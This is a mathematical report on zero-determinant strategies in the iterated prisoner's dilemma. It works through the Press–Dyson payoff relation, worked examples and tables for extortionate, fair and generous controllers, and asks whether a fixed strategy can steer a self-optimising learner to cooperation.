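# Can a fixed zero-determinant strategy reliably steer a self-optimising learner to mutual cooperation?

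## The game, the two players and the argument to be tested

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Game theorists have used the game since the 1950s as a simple model of cooperation between self-interested parties. Much of their work concerns the repeated game, in which the same two players play many times and can react to each other's earlier choices. In the first experiment, in early 1950, RAND Corporation researchers Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play the game one hundred times in succession, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

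Six decades later, Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that one player can pick a strategy that forces a straight-line relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. In this report, the controller is the player that picks such a strategy and never changes it, and the learner is the player that keeps adjusting its strategy to raise its own payoff. The papers call them X and Y. If the line slopes upward, the learner cannot raise its own payoff without also raising the controller's. The argument to be tested is that the controller can therefore steer a selfish learner into cooperation without ever changing its own strategy.

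### One round of the game

Each round has four possible payoffs. A player receives R (the reward) if both cooperate, P (the punishment) if both defect, T (the temptation) if it defects against a cooperator, and S (the sucker's payoff) if it cooperates against a defector. The conventional values are R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and S = 0. In each cell below, the controller's payoff comes first.

| | Learner cooperates | Learner defects |
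|---|---|---|
| **Controller cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Controller defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So two players who each follow their own interest in a single round get 1 each when they could have had 3.

Two further inequalities, both involving the sum S + T, matter when the game is repeated. If the players take turns exploiting each other, each averages (S + T)/2 per round, which is 2.5 with the conventional values. Steady cooperation is better than turn-taking if 2R > S + T, and turn-taking is better than steady defection if S + T > 2P. The conventional values satisfy both conditions, since 2P = 2, S + T = 5 and 2R = 6, but a prisoner's dilemma can violate either one. The first condition is sometimes part of the definition of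 the game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the second never is, to its author's knowledge, although *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Chen and Zinger, 2014) describes the pair as a typical assumption in the literature.

### Strategies that remember one round

If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Theorists avoid this by letting the game continue forever and scoring each player on its long-run average payoff per round.

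In a memory-one strategy, the probability of cooperating depends only on the outcome of the previous round. There are four possible outcomes, so four probabilities describe the whole strategy, apart from the opening move. The controller's strategy is **p** = ($p_{CC}$, $p_{CD}$, $p_{DC}$, $p_{DD}$) and the learner's is **q** = ($q_{CC}$, $q_{CD}$, $q_{DC}$, $q_{DD}$), where each subscript lists the player's own last move first. For example, $p_{CD}$ is the probability that the controller cooperates after it cooperated and the learner defected, while $q_{CD}$ is the probability that the learner cooperates after it cooperated and the controller defected. Both describe how a player responds to having just received the sucker's payoff.

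| Strategy | Four probabilities | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | (0, 0, 0, 0) | defects after everything |
| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | copies the other player's last move |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | (1, 0, 0, 1) | cooperates if both players last moved alike |
| Repeat | (1, 1, 0, 0) | copies its own last move |

The famous strategy tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation, scored highest in both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran. The entrants in the second had all seen the results of the first.

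Four numbers are enough to describe the learner here, even though it could remember far more. Press and Dyson proved that, against a memory-one controller, any longer-memory strategy earns both players exactly what some memory-one strategy would have earned them.

The papers order their entries differently, so readers need to check the order before using a formula from one paper with values from another. Press and Dyson number the four outcomes and quote the conventional payoffs as (T, R, P, S) = (5, 3, 1, 0). Mirani and McAvoy (2021), in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, list payoffs as (R, S, T, P) and use letter subscripts with the player's own move first. Chen and Zinger keep the own-move-first order for strategies but swap the second and third entries of the payoff lists. They also rescale the game so that P = 0 and R = 1, which turns the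 conventional T and S into 2 and −1/2. Mixing up the orders is easy and can cause serious errors. For example, tit-for-tat written with the other player's move first is (1, 1, 0, 0), which in the own-move-first order is "repeat", a strategy that ignores the other player.

### From two strategies to two payoffs

Once both strategies are set, the outcome of one round determines the probabilities of the four possible outcomes of the next. The sequence of outcomes is therefore a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Each state's name gives the controller's move first, so CD means that the controller cooperated and the learner defected. The table below gives each player's probability of cooperating after each outcome.

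| Last outcome | Chance that the controller cooperates | Chance that the learner cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| **CC** | $p_{CC}$ | $q_{CC}$ |
| **CD** | $p_{CD}$ | $q_{DC}$ |
| **DC** | $p_{DC}$ | $q_{CD}$ |
| **DD** | $p_{DD}$ | $q_{DD}$ |

The letters are swapped in the two middle rows because each player's own move is listed first, so one player's CD is the other's DC. Neither player sees the other's new move before choosing, so the probability of each next outcome is the product of the probabilities of the two players' moves. For each player, this is the probability in the table if they cooperate, or one minus it if they defect. For instance, the chain moves from CD to CC with probability $p_{CD}q_{DC}$ and to DD with probability $(1-p_{CD})(1-q_{DC})$. The chain's transition matrix contains sixteen such products, one for each combination of current and next outcome.

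When a tit-for-tat controller plays a learner that always defects, the first outcome is CD because the controller opens with cooperation. The chain then moves to DD and stays there. In the first round the controller gets 0 and the learner gets 5, and in every later round each gets 1. After n rounds their averages are 1 − 1/n and 1 + 4/n. Both approach 1, so the learner's first-round gain does not affect its long-run score.

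With probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 the chain keeps moving, and the long-run payoff comes from the share of rounds it spends in each state. Suppose the same controller meets a learner that ignores history and cooperates with probability c in every round, so that **q** = (c, c, c, c). The controller's move is always the learner's previous move, so the controller also cooperates in a share c of rounds, independently of what the learner does now. The four shares are therefore c² for CC, c(1 − c) for CD, (1 − c)c for DC and (1 − c)² for DD. These shares should reproduce themselves from one round to the next, and they do: the chance of reaching CC is c from CC or DC and zero from the other two states, which gives c × [c² + (1 − c)c] = c². Weighting the learner's payoffs by the shares gives

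3c² + 5c(1 − c) + 0 + (1 − c)² = 1 + 3c − c².

The controller earns the same amount as the learner, because CD and DC are equally common. If the learner tosses a fair coin, both earn 2.25.

For some pairs of strategies, the long-run average depends on how play began. Two tit-for-tat players who open with mutual cooperation keep cooperating and earn 3 each. If one of them opens with a defection, they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5, and if both do, they earn 1 forever. Mirani and McAvoy point out that this dependence arises only for certain combinations of zeros and ones in the two strategies. A small chance of error removes it but can lower the average. If both tit-for-tat players sometimes make the opposite move by mistake, however rarely, their long-run average falls to that of two players who choose each move by coin toss.

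### The learner's landscape

When the controller's strategy is fixed, the learner's long-run payoff depends only on the learner's own four probabilities. In the payoff landscape, each point is a possible learner strategy and the height is its payoff. A learner that makes small changes and keeps those that increase its payoff climbs this landscape. The controller's strategy determines the landscape's shape.

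The next table gives the learner's long-run payoff against three controllers when it uses strategies that cooperate with the same probability c after every outcome. The first controller plays tit-for-tat and the second always defects. The third, with strategy (1, 0, 0.05, 0.05), cooperates as long as both players do, defects after the learner defects, and from then on has a one-in-twenty chance each round of returning to cooperation.

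| Controller | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.67 | c = 0.9 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 2.25 | 2.56 | 2.89 | 3.00 |
| Always-defect | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Grudge-holder | 1.19 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 1.13 | 3.00 |

Against tit-for-tat, the learner's payoff rises as it cooperates more, all the way to full cooperation. Against always-defect, its payoff falls as it cooperates more, so a learner that adjusts its strategy to raise its payoff learns to defect. Against the grudge-holder, the payoff is lowest near c = 0.67. A learner that starts above this value cooperates more and reaches a payoff of 3. One that starts below it gains slightly from each small reduction in cooperation and ends at always-defect, with a payoff of 1.19.

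That finishing point is a local optimum, a strategy that no small change improves even though a distant strategy has a higher payoff. The distant strategy is the global optimum, the highest point of the whole landscape. The grudge-holder does not force a line between the payoffs, so we cannot yet conclude anything from its valley about controllers that do. But the example shows that knowing where the highest point lies does not settle whether a climber reaches it. Chen and Zinger make this point about controllers that do force a line. Even if full cooperation is known to be the learner's best strategy, the learner might stop at a lower peak.

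### The argument in five premises

The case for steering by a fixed strategy runs as follows.

1. The controller can enforce a line: it can choose a strategy that holds the two long-run payoffs to a straight-line relation, whatever the learner does.
2. On an upward line, the learner's gain is also the controller's gain.
3. The top of the line is mutual cooperation.
4. The learner climbs its own long-run payoff.
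5. Every climb ends at the top.

Therefore the controller can leave its strategy in place and wait for mutual cooperation.

Press and Dyson drew a conclusion of this form, but for a controller seeking the larger share. They advised such a controller, when facing a learner that merely optimises, to "go to lunch leaving her fixed strategy mindlessly in place". Chen and Zinger describe the benevolent version, in which the controller aims for mutual cooperation and gets it from a learner that does not try to increase the joint total.

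Premise 1 is a theorem, though it does not make every line available. Strategies that enforce such a line are called zero-determinant (ZD) strategies, after the determinant that vanishes in Press and Dyson's proof. Tit-for-tat is one of them, and its line makes the two players' payoffs equal. Premise 2 follows by arithmetic if the line slopes upward, but the controller chooses whether it does. Press and Dyson also found strategies that fix the learner's payoff at any single value from P to R. Against one of those, the learner gets the same payoff whatever it does, so it has no higher payoff to move towards.

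Whether premise 3 holds depends on both the line the controller chooses and the payoffs of the game, which the controller may not be free to set. Different upward lines can have different highest points. Where S + T exceeds 2R, a pair that takes turns defecting earns more than a pair that cooperates steadily.

Premise 4 is a fairly demanding assumption about the learner. The learner must care only about its own payoff, judge a strategy by its average payoff over many rounds rather than by the next move, and treat the controller as part of its surroundings. Press and Dyson call such a player "evolutionary" and contrast it with one that has a theory of mind, meaning one that believes the controller has a strategy and can change it in response. Chen and Zinger prefer "adapting", since "evolutionary" already has another meaning in game theory.

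Press and Dyson supported premise 5 with numerical evidence but said they had no general proof. In one experiment with the conventional payoffs, they ran ten versions of the learner that differed in how easily they could change each of their four probabilities. All ten reached the maximum, as did a much larger number of further runs. Chen and Zinger later proved the premise for every upward-sloping ZD strategy, provided that S + T lies between 2P and 2R, and Mirani and McAvoy then took up the games outside that range.

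The scope of such a proof depends on which learning rules count as climbing. Chen and Zinger allow any rule under which the learner's strategy changes smoothly, its payoff rises throughout, and it neither stops while improvement is still possible nor slows towards a standstill. Mirani and McAvoy study one rule, in which the learner repeatedly takes small steps in the direction of steepest increase. A learner that improves by some other process, such as trial and error on noisy scores from short runs of play, may loosely satisfy premise 4 but fall outside the theorem behind premise 5.

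## The payoff relation that a zero-determinant strategy enforces

Premise 1, that a controller can enforce a linear relation between the two players' payoffs, rests on about a page of linear algebra. Press and Dyson use the Markov chain of outcomes to write each player's long-run payoff as a determinant in which one column contains only the controller's probabilities. The controller can choose that column to make the determinant zero.

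### The determinant formula

Let **v** be the vector of long-run shares of the four outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, with the controller's move written first. These shares stay the same from one round to the next, so **v**M = **v**, where M is the transition matrix. Subtracting **v** from both sides gives **v**M′ = 0, where M′ is M with 1 subtracted from each diagonal entry. Since **v** is nonzero, the determinant of M′ is zero.

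The adjugate of a square matrix is a matrix built from the determinants of its smaller blocks. The adjugate times the original matrix equals the determinant times the identity matrix. For M′ that product is zero, so each row of the adjugate satisfies the same equation as **v**. If the chain has only one set of long-run shares, each row must then be a multiple of **v**. The entries of the fourth row are, up to sign, the 3 × 3 determinants that remain after deleting the last column of M′ and one row at a time. When a 4 × 4 determinant is expanded along its last column, these same entries multiply the numbers in that column. So if we replace the last column of M′ with any four numbers **f**, the determinant equals a constant that does not depend on **f** times **v** · **f**, the sum of the four numbers weighted by the shares.

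Adding one column to another leaves a determinant unchanged. Press and Dyson add the first column to the second and to the third, which gives

$$D(\mathbf p,\mathbf q,\mathbf f)=\det\begin{pmatrix} p_{CC}q_{CC}-1 & p_{CC}-1 & q_{CC}-1 & f_1\\ p_{CD}q_{DC} & p_{CD}-1 & q_{DC} & f_2\\ p_{DC}q_{CD} & p_{DC} & q_{CD}-1 & f_3\\ p_{DD}q_{DD} & p_{DD} & q_{DD} & f_4\end{pmatrix}$$

The second column no longer contains the learner's probabilities. This is because the first column of M holds the chance of moving to CC and the second holds the chance of moving to CD. Their sum is the chance that the controller cooperates next, which the learner's new move does not affect.

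The last column is free, so we can put payoffs in it. The controller's payoffs are **x** = (R, S, T, P) and the learner's are **y** = (R, T, S, P). Writing $\pi_X$ and $\pi_Y$ for the long-run payoffs of controller and learner, and **1** for a column of ones,

$$\alpha\pi_X+\beta\pi_Y+\gamma=\frac{D(\mathbf p,\mathbf q,\ \alpha\mathbf x+\beta\mathbf y+\gamma\mathbf 1)}{D(\mathbf p,\mathbf q,\mathbf 1)}$$

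for any constants α, β and γ. The denominator removes the unknown constant.

A determinant is zero whenever one column is a multiple of another. If the controller picks **p** so that the second column is a multiple of the last, the numerator is zero, so $\alpha\pi_X+\beta\pi_Y+\gamma=0$. The learner's probabilities appear only in the first and third columns, so this relation holds whatever probabilities the learner chooses.

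### Four formulas and a worked example

For the line $(\pi_X-\kappa)=\chi(\pi_Y-\kappa)$, the last column is the gap (**x** − κ) − χ(**y** − κ), worked out for each outcome. Setting the second column equal to φ times this gap and solving row by row gives the formulas that Mirani and McAvoy use:

$$\begin{aligned} p_{CC}&=1-\phi(\chi-1)(R-\kappa)\\ p_{CD}&=1-\phi\,[\kappa-S+\chi(T-\kappa)]\\ p_{DC}&=\phi\,[T-\kappa+\chi(\kappa-S)]\\ p_{DD}&=\phi(\chi-1)(\kappa-P)\end{aligned}$$

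The 2012 paper's version for κ = P contains a slip, which Chen and Zinger correct by replacing φ with (P − S)φ. With the conventional payoffs, P − S = 1, so the slip doesn't affect the paper's numbers.

Take κ = 3, χ = 2 and φ = 0.1 with the conventional payoffs.

| Last outcome | Controller's payoff | Learner's payoff | Gap | φ × gap | Controller cooperates with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
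| **CC** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| **CD** | 0 | 5 | −7 | −0.7 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
| **DC** | 5 | 0 | 8 | 0.8 | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 |
| **DD** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 |

The strategy is therefore (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2). The controller always cooperates after mutual cooperation. If it cooperated and the learner defected, it cooperates in the next round with probability 0.3. After exploiting the learner, it usually cooperates.

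Suppose the learner always defects. Only CD and DD can then occur, and if x is the long-run share of CD, x = 0.3x + 0.2(1 − x), so x = 2/9. The controller earns 7/9, about 0.78, and the learner earns 5 × 2/9 + 7/9 = 17/9, about 1.89. The controller is 2.22 below the baseline of 3 and the learner 1.11 below it, which is the two-to-one ratio that χ = 2 requires. If the learner always cooperates, the controller soon cooperates too and never stops, so both earn 3. Two other learners land in between:

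| Learner | Controller's payoff | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 0.78 | 1.89 |
| Does the opposite of the controller's last move | 2.03 | 2.52 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 2.12 | 2.56 |
| Always cooperates | 3.00 | 3.00 |

In every row, the controller's shortfall from 3 is twice the learner's.

### Which lines a controller can choose

The four numbers must be probabilities, which restricts all three parameters. For an upward line, φ must be positive and at most 1 divided by the larger of the two square brackets in the formulas. In the example they are 7 and 8, so φ can be anything above 0 up to 1/8. At φ = 1/8 the strategy is (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), which matches the recipe for this line that Shulman (2012) worked out separately in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*. At φ = 0.01 it is (1, 0.93, 0.08, 0.02). All these strategies enforce the same line.

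They differ in how fast payoffs approach their long-run values, which is why *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* calls φ the convergence factor. Against a learner that always defects, the controller's probability of cooperating approaches 2/9 in either case, but the remaining distance shrinks by nine-tenths per round at φ = 0.1 and by only about one-tenth at φ = 0.01. At φ = 0 the strategy is "repeat", (1, 1, 0, 0), and enforces no payoff relation.

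The baseline κ and slope χ also have limits. To keep $p_{CC}$ at or below 1 and $p_{DD}$ at or above 0, neither φ(χ − 1)(R − κ) nor φ(χ − 1)(κ − P) can be negative. Except when χ = 1, where κ cancels out of the relation, this puts κ between P and R and gives φ the same sign as χ − 1. A slope between 0 and 1 would therefore make φ negative, which would push $p_{CD}$ above 1. So an upward line needs χ ≥ 1, which means the controller's payoff must respond at least as strongly as the learner's. Downward lines are also possible if they are steep enough. For example, with κ = 3 and the conventional payoffs, they need χ ≤ −1.5.

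Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) point out in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* that the baseline is also the payoff a controller would earn against a copy of itself. If both players enforce the same line with a slope above 1, each player's payoff must be χ times as far from κ as the other's, which is possible only if both payoffs equal κ.

Hilbe and colleagues note that even a controller that ignores history always enforces a line, though the controller need not fit the four formulas, and that these lines slope downward. For example, a controller that chooses its move by coin toss every round enforces a line with slope −7/3 through the point where both players earn 2.25. A learner facing it earns 3 by always defecting and leaves the controller 0.5, or earns 1.5 by always cooperating and gives the controller 4. On such a line, one player gains only when the other loses. Press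 and Dyson added upward-sloping lines, which a controller can enforce by reacting to the learner's moves.

### A proof that needs no determinant

The determinant formula is undefined for some pairs of strategies, because $D(\mathbf p,\mathbf q,\mathbf 1)$ is zero and the formula gives 0/0. This happens when the controller (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2) faces a learner that cooperates until either player defects and then always defects. If both open with cooperation, they earn 3 each in every round. If either opens with defection, the controller averages 0.78 in the long run and the learner 1.89. Both payoff pairs lie on the enforced line, but the formula can't be used to show this.

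Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, gives a short argument that covers such cases. The second column of the determinant has a plain meaning: it is the change in the controller's probability of cooperating from one round to the next. After CC the controller has just cooperated and will do so again with probability $p_{CC}$, a change of $p_{CC}-1$. After DC it has just defected, and the change is $p_{DC}$. Write $a_t$ for the probability that the controller cooperates in round t. Under a ZD strategy the change after each outcome is φ times the gap, so

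$$a_{t+1}-a_t=\phi\times(\text{expected gap in round }t).$$

Summing over the first n rounds cancels the intermediate terms on the left and leaves $a_{n+1}-a_1$, which lies between −1 and 1. The total expected gap therefore never exceeds 1/φ in either direction, however long the game lasts. For the example strategy this bound is 10, so the average gap per round is at most 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 1,000. Choosing φ = 1/8 lowers the bound to 8.

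Earlier results for games without discounting relied on the assumption that the long-run shares of the outcomes converge. Ueda gives an example where they do not, in which a tit-for-tat controller plays against a learner that alternates between blocks of cooperation and defection, each three times as long as the one before. The learner's overall share of cooperation swings between about one-quarter and three-quarters forever, and with the conventional payoffs, both players' running averages swing between about 1.5 and 2.5. Neither player has a long-run average payoff, but their expected totals never differ by more than 5 points, so the expected difference per round goes to zero.

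The results above concern expected payoffs. In a single run, the controller's random choices add scatter, which shrinks more slowly than Ueda's bound on the expected gap. For the example strategy, the standard deviation of the average gap due to these choices is at most 5/√n after n rounds. After 10,000 rounds this limit is 0.05, while Ueda's bound is 0.001. Experimenters also have to allow for the finite number of rounds, and *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* gives a range for expected payoffs in that case, which depends on φ and on the probability that the controller cooperates in the first round.

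### Why memory and rapid changes do not help the learner

Ueda's argument assumes only that the controller's next move depends on the last outcome alone. Because it assumes nothing about the learner, the same equation holds even if the learner remembers a thousand rounds, changes its strategy every round, or sees the controller's current move before choosing its own. The learner's choices affect which outcomes occur, but the controller's reactions to those outcomes keep the total gap within its limit.

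Press and Dyson use averaging to prove that it makes no difference if the learner has a longer memory than its opponent. They average the learner's probability of cooperating over all the rounds that follow a given outcome, say CC, regardless of the earlier history, and do the same for the other three outcomes. A memory-one learner with these four averages would produce the same shares of outcomes, and so the same payoffs, as the original learner. The method also covers a learner that tries to escape the enforced payoff relation by changing strategy faster than the Markov chain can settle.

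This equivalence concerns payoffs, not how a learner with a longer memory searches. Two learners confined to the same line can still move along it differently.

Dimou and McAvoy (2025) prove in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* that a controller can enforce any relation in expectation that it could enforce with unlimited memory by using only the learner's move in the previous round and the probability with which the controller itself cooperated in that round.

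### Games that may end

In many real interactions the future counts for less than the present. Dimou and McAvoy model this with a discount factor λ, the probability that the game continues after each round, so that the average game lasts 1/(1 − λ) rounds. Early rounds then carry more weight, and the controller may run out of time to correct an early imbalance. It can still enforce an upward line exactly, in expectation, if λ is large enough. For payoffs with R + P ≤ S + T, which include the conventional ones, the minimum is

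$$\lambda_{\min}=1-\frac{(\chi-1)(R-P)}{\chi T-S-(\chi-1)P}.$$

The baseline κ does not appear in it. With the conventional payoffs:

| Slope χ | Minimum λ | Average length of game, in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 0.963 | 27 |
| 1.5 | 0.857 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.778 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.619 | 2.6 |

These games are surprisingly short, but the controller has to adapt its strategy to λ and choose its opening move carefully. For instance, if the game continues with probability λ = 0.9, a controller can enforce the example line by opening with cooperation and then playing roughly (1, 0.22, 0.78, 0.11). Against a learner that always defects, the expected payoffs are then 1.89 for the learner and 0.78 for the controller, the same as in the infinite game.

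Dimou and McAvoy prove that, in a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs for both players, a controller can enforce exactly equal payoffs only over an infinite horizon. For example, an always-defecting learner finishes the first round 5 points ahead of a tit-for-tat controller. That lead vanishes from an infinite average, but it counts in a game that may end. Dimou and McAvoy also note that the controller works with weighted sums of payoffs and in general cannot enforce a curve such as $\pi_X=\pi_Y^2$.

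### Equalizers: a line with nothing to climb

Setting α = 0 leaves the controller's own payoff out of the relation and gives the strategies that fix the learner's payoff. Game theorists call them equalizers, and Ueda credits them to a 1997 paper by Maarten Boerlijst, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. With the conventional payoffs, Shulman's recipe is to choose two small positive numbers $e_1$ and $e_2$ and play

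$$(1-e_1,\ \ 1-2e_1-e_2,\ \ \tfrac12(e_1+3e_2),\ \ e_2).$$

The learner then earns $(e_1+3e_2)/(e_1+e_2)$, the average of P = 1 and R = 3 weighted by $e_1$ and $e_2$. Shulman explains that the controller cannot set the learner's payoff outside the range from 1 to 3, because the learner gets at least 1 if it always defects and at most 3 if it always cooperates.

Setting both numbers to 1/3 gives (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3), the strategy that Ueda used to test the bound. Across a million simulated games against a learner that moved at random after the first round, the learner's average total stayed within 3 points of twice the number of rounds, as the bound requires. Against this controller, a learner earns 2 per round whether it always defects or always cooperates, but the controller earns 0.75 per round in the first case and 3.67 in the second.

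An equalizer cannot steer the learner, because the learner receives the same payoff whatever strategy it plays. The controller's own payoff still depends on the learner's strategy. Press and Dyson suggest that a controller could guide the learner by switching between equalizers, setting a higher payoff after behaviour it wants to encourage. But a controller that responds to the learner in this way no longer has a fixed strategy. The controller also cannot fix its own payoff. When Press and Dyson solved for a strategy that would do so, the only one with valid probabilities was "repeat", which does not fix the controller's payoff.

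Equalizers are the limit of ever steeper lines, so making an upward line steeper weakens the learner's incentive to cooperate. With κ = 3, the learner's payoff ranges from 1.89 to 3 when χ = 2, but only from 2.88 to 3 when χ = 20. The learner still does best by cooperating, but noise in its estimates could more easily hide the smaller gain.

### Which payoffs are possible and which one occurs

Without a controller, the possible pairs of long-run payoffs fill a four-sided region whose corners are the payoffs of the four outcomes. Fixing an ordinary memory-one strategy shrinks this region to a polygon, which has at most eleven corners according to Mirani and McAvoy, while a ZD strategy reduces it to a line segment.

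If the learner always defects, only CD and DD occur, so the payoff pair must lie at the one point where the controller's line crosses the edge between those two corners. This point is one end of the segment. The other end, reached when the learner always cooperates, is where the line crosses the edge between CC and DC, so φ does not affect either end.

The controller's strategy fixes a line segment of possible payoff pairs, and the learner's behaviour determines where on that segment the payoffs fall. If the learner always defects against (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2), the controller averages 0.78 per round, less than the 1 it would get by always defecting too. The payoff relation holds exactly in that game, even though the two players never cooperate in the same round.

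## Extortionate, fair and generous strategies: which end in mutual cooperation

Premise 3 concerns the other end of the segment, where the learner always cooperates. In games where S + T is less than 2R, as with the conventional payoffs, this end is the highest point of every upward-sloping line. But reaching it doesn't guarantee mutual cooperation, because some controllers keep defecting against a learner that always cooperates.

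Press and Dyson's main example is an extortionate controller with the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), which enforces a line with baseline P = 1 and slope 3. The controller's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is therefore three times the learner's. After a round of mutual cooperation, the controller defects with probability 2/13.

When the learner always cooperates, only CC and DC can occur. If x is the long-run share of CC, then x = (11/13)x + (7/26)(1 − x), so x = 7/11 and the controller defects in 4 of every 11 rounds on average. The controller's average payoff per round is 41/11 (about 3.73) and the learner's is 21/11 (about 1.91). The learner can't do better than this, so a learner that successfully climbs to its highest payoff ends up cooperating in every round while the controller keeps defecting at that rate.

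### How far the top of the line is from mutual cooperation

The same reasoning works for any upward line. Let d be the share of rounds in which the controller defects against a learner that always cooperates. The controller then averages R + d(T − R) and the learner R − d(R − S). Both payoffs must lie on the line with baseline κ and slope χ, which gives

$$d=\frac{(\chi-1)(R-\kappa)}{(T-R)+\chi(R-S)}.$$

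Putting d back into the two averages gives the best scores on the line:

$$\pi_X^{*}=R+\frac{(\chi-1)(R-\kappa)(T-R)}{(T-R)+\chi(R-S)},\qquad \pi_Y^{*}=R-\frac{(\chi-1)(R-\kappa)(R-S)}{(T-R)+\chi(R-S)}.$$

Chen and Zinger give these formulas in their rescaled units, and Press and Dyson give the case κ = P.

Mutual cooperation is at the top of the line only if d = 0, which happens only when χ = 1 or κ = R. The first case is a fair strategy, which has slope 1 and gives both players equal payoffs. The second includes generous strategies, which have baseline R and a slope above 1, so the controller bears the larger part of any shortfall from mutual cooperation. An extortionate strategy has baseline P and a slope above 1, so the controller takes the larger part of any gain over mutual defection. Its d is always positive, so mutual cooperation is never at the top of its line.

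The controller's first probability, $p_{CC}$, equals 1 in exactly the same two cases, so it provides a quick check. If it is below 1, the controller will eventually break off mutual cooperation without provocation.

Some lines fall between extortion and generosity. With κ = 2, χ = 2 and φ = 0.1, the strategy is (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1). Against a learner that always cooperates, this controller defects in one round out of eight, scoring 3.25 to the learner's 2.63. The defection rate is proportional to R − κ, so a strategy meant to be generous, but with its baseline κ set slightly too low, still comes close to mutual cooperation. At κ = 2.9 and χ = 2, the controller would defect in about one round in eighty.

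Each round in which the controller defects against a cooperator lowers the joint payoff from 2R to S + T, so the joint loss per round is d(2R − S − T). With the conventional payoffs this is simply d. For extortionate strategies the best scores are:

| Slope χ | Share of rounds in which the controller defects | Controller | Learner | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
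| 1.5 | 0.15 | 3.31 | 2.54 | 5.85 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 5.53 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 5.44 |
| limit as χ grows | 0.67 | 4.33 | 1.00 | 5.33 |

The joint loss is small, at most two-thirds of a point out of six, and most of what the learner loses goes to the controller. So if the controller's only aim is to raise its own score, there is a reason to prefer extortion. But if the aim is mutual cooperation, premise 3 fails for every extortionate strategy, even if the learner does everything the argument requires.

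### What the learner gains by cooperating

The three types also differ in how much the learner gains by switching from always defecting to always cooperating. The table compares Press and Dyson's extortioner, a fair strategy, and the generous example with baseline 3 and slope 2. The controller's score comes first in each pair.

| Controller's strategy | Learner always defects | Learner always cooperates | Learner's gain |
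|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.73, 1.91 | 0.91 |
| Fair (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.00, 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Generous (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2) | 0.78, 1.89 | 3.00, 3.00 | 1.11 |

Under the fair strategy, the learner gains R − P = 2 by switching from always defecting to always cooperating. No upward-sloping line allows a larger gain, because the learner earns at most R by always cooperating and at least P by always defecting.

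Extortion reduces the learner's gain from cooperating by taking part of the reward for full cooperation, and generosity reduces it by softening the penalty for full defection. At equal slopes, generosity leaves the learner with less reason to cooperate than extortion does. With the conventional payoffs and slope χ, the learner's gain is 10/(2 + 3χ) under extortion and 10/(1 + 4χ) under generosity. These are 1.25 and 1.11 at slope 2, and 0.91 and 0.77 at slope 3. The advantage of generosity for steering is that its line ends at mutual cooperation, but to give the learner a strong incentive as well, the controller should keep the slope close to 1.

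For a learner that makes small changes, the total gain from moving from full defection to full cooperation may matter less than the payoff from its first cooperative move. Suppose the learner cooperates once after a round of mutual defection with the extortioner, then goes back to defecting. It earns 0 instead of 1 in the round where it cooperates. The extortioner cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26, and after each round in which it cooperates, it does so again with probability 1/2. On average, the learner gets to exploit a cooperating opponent for 7/13 of a round. A full round of this is worth 4 points more than mutual defection, so the learner gains about 2.15 points for the 1 it lost, a net gain of 1.15.

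For extortionate strategies, the net gain from this first move is 15/(1 + 4χ), which is only 0.37 at slope χ = 10. This follows from a formula that Press and Dyson derived to check that a fully defecting learner would start to move. The fair strategy in the table returns a full round of exploitation, for a net gain of 3, and the generous strategy gives a net gain of 1.56.

These figures are for a learner that counts only its own points. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* describes an experiment in which people facing an extortioner refused to cooperate fully, although refusing cost them money.

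### The cost when the learner never improves

A controller that commits to a strategy in advance also risks meeting a partner that doesn't learn. The next table gives the controller's long-run payoff against four partners that never change their strategies.

| Partner | Extortionate controller | Fair controller | Generous controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 2.56 | 2.25 | 2.12 |
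| Plays tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 1.00 or 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

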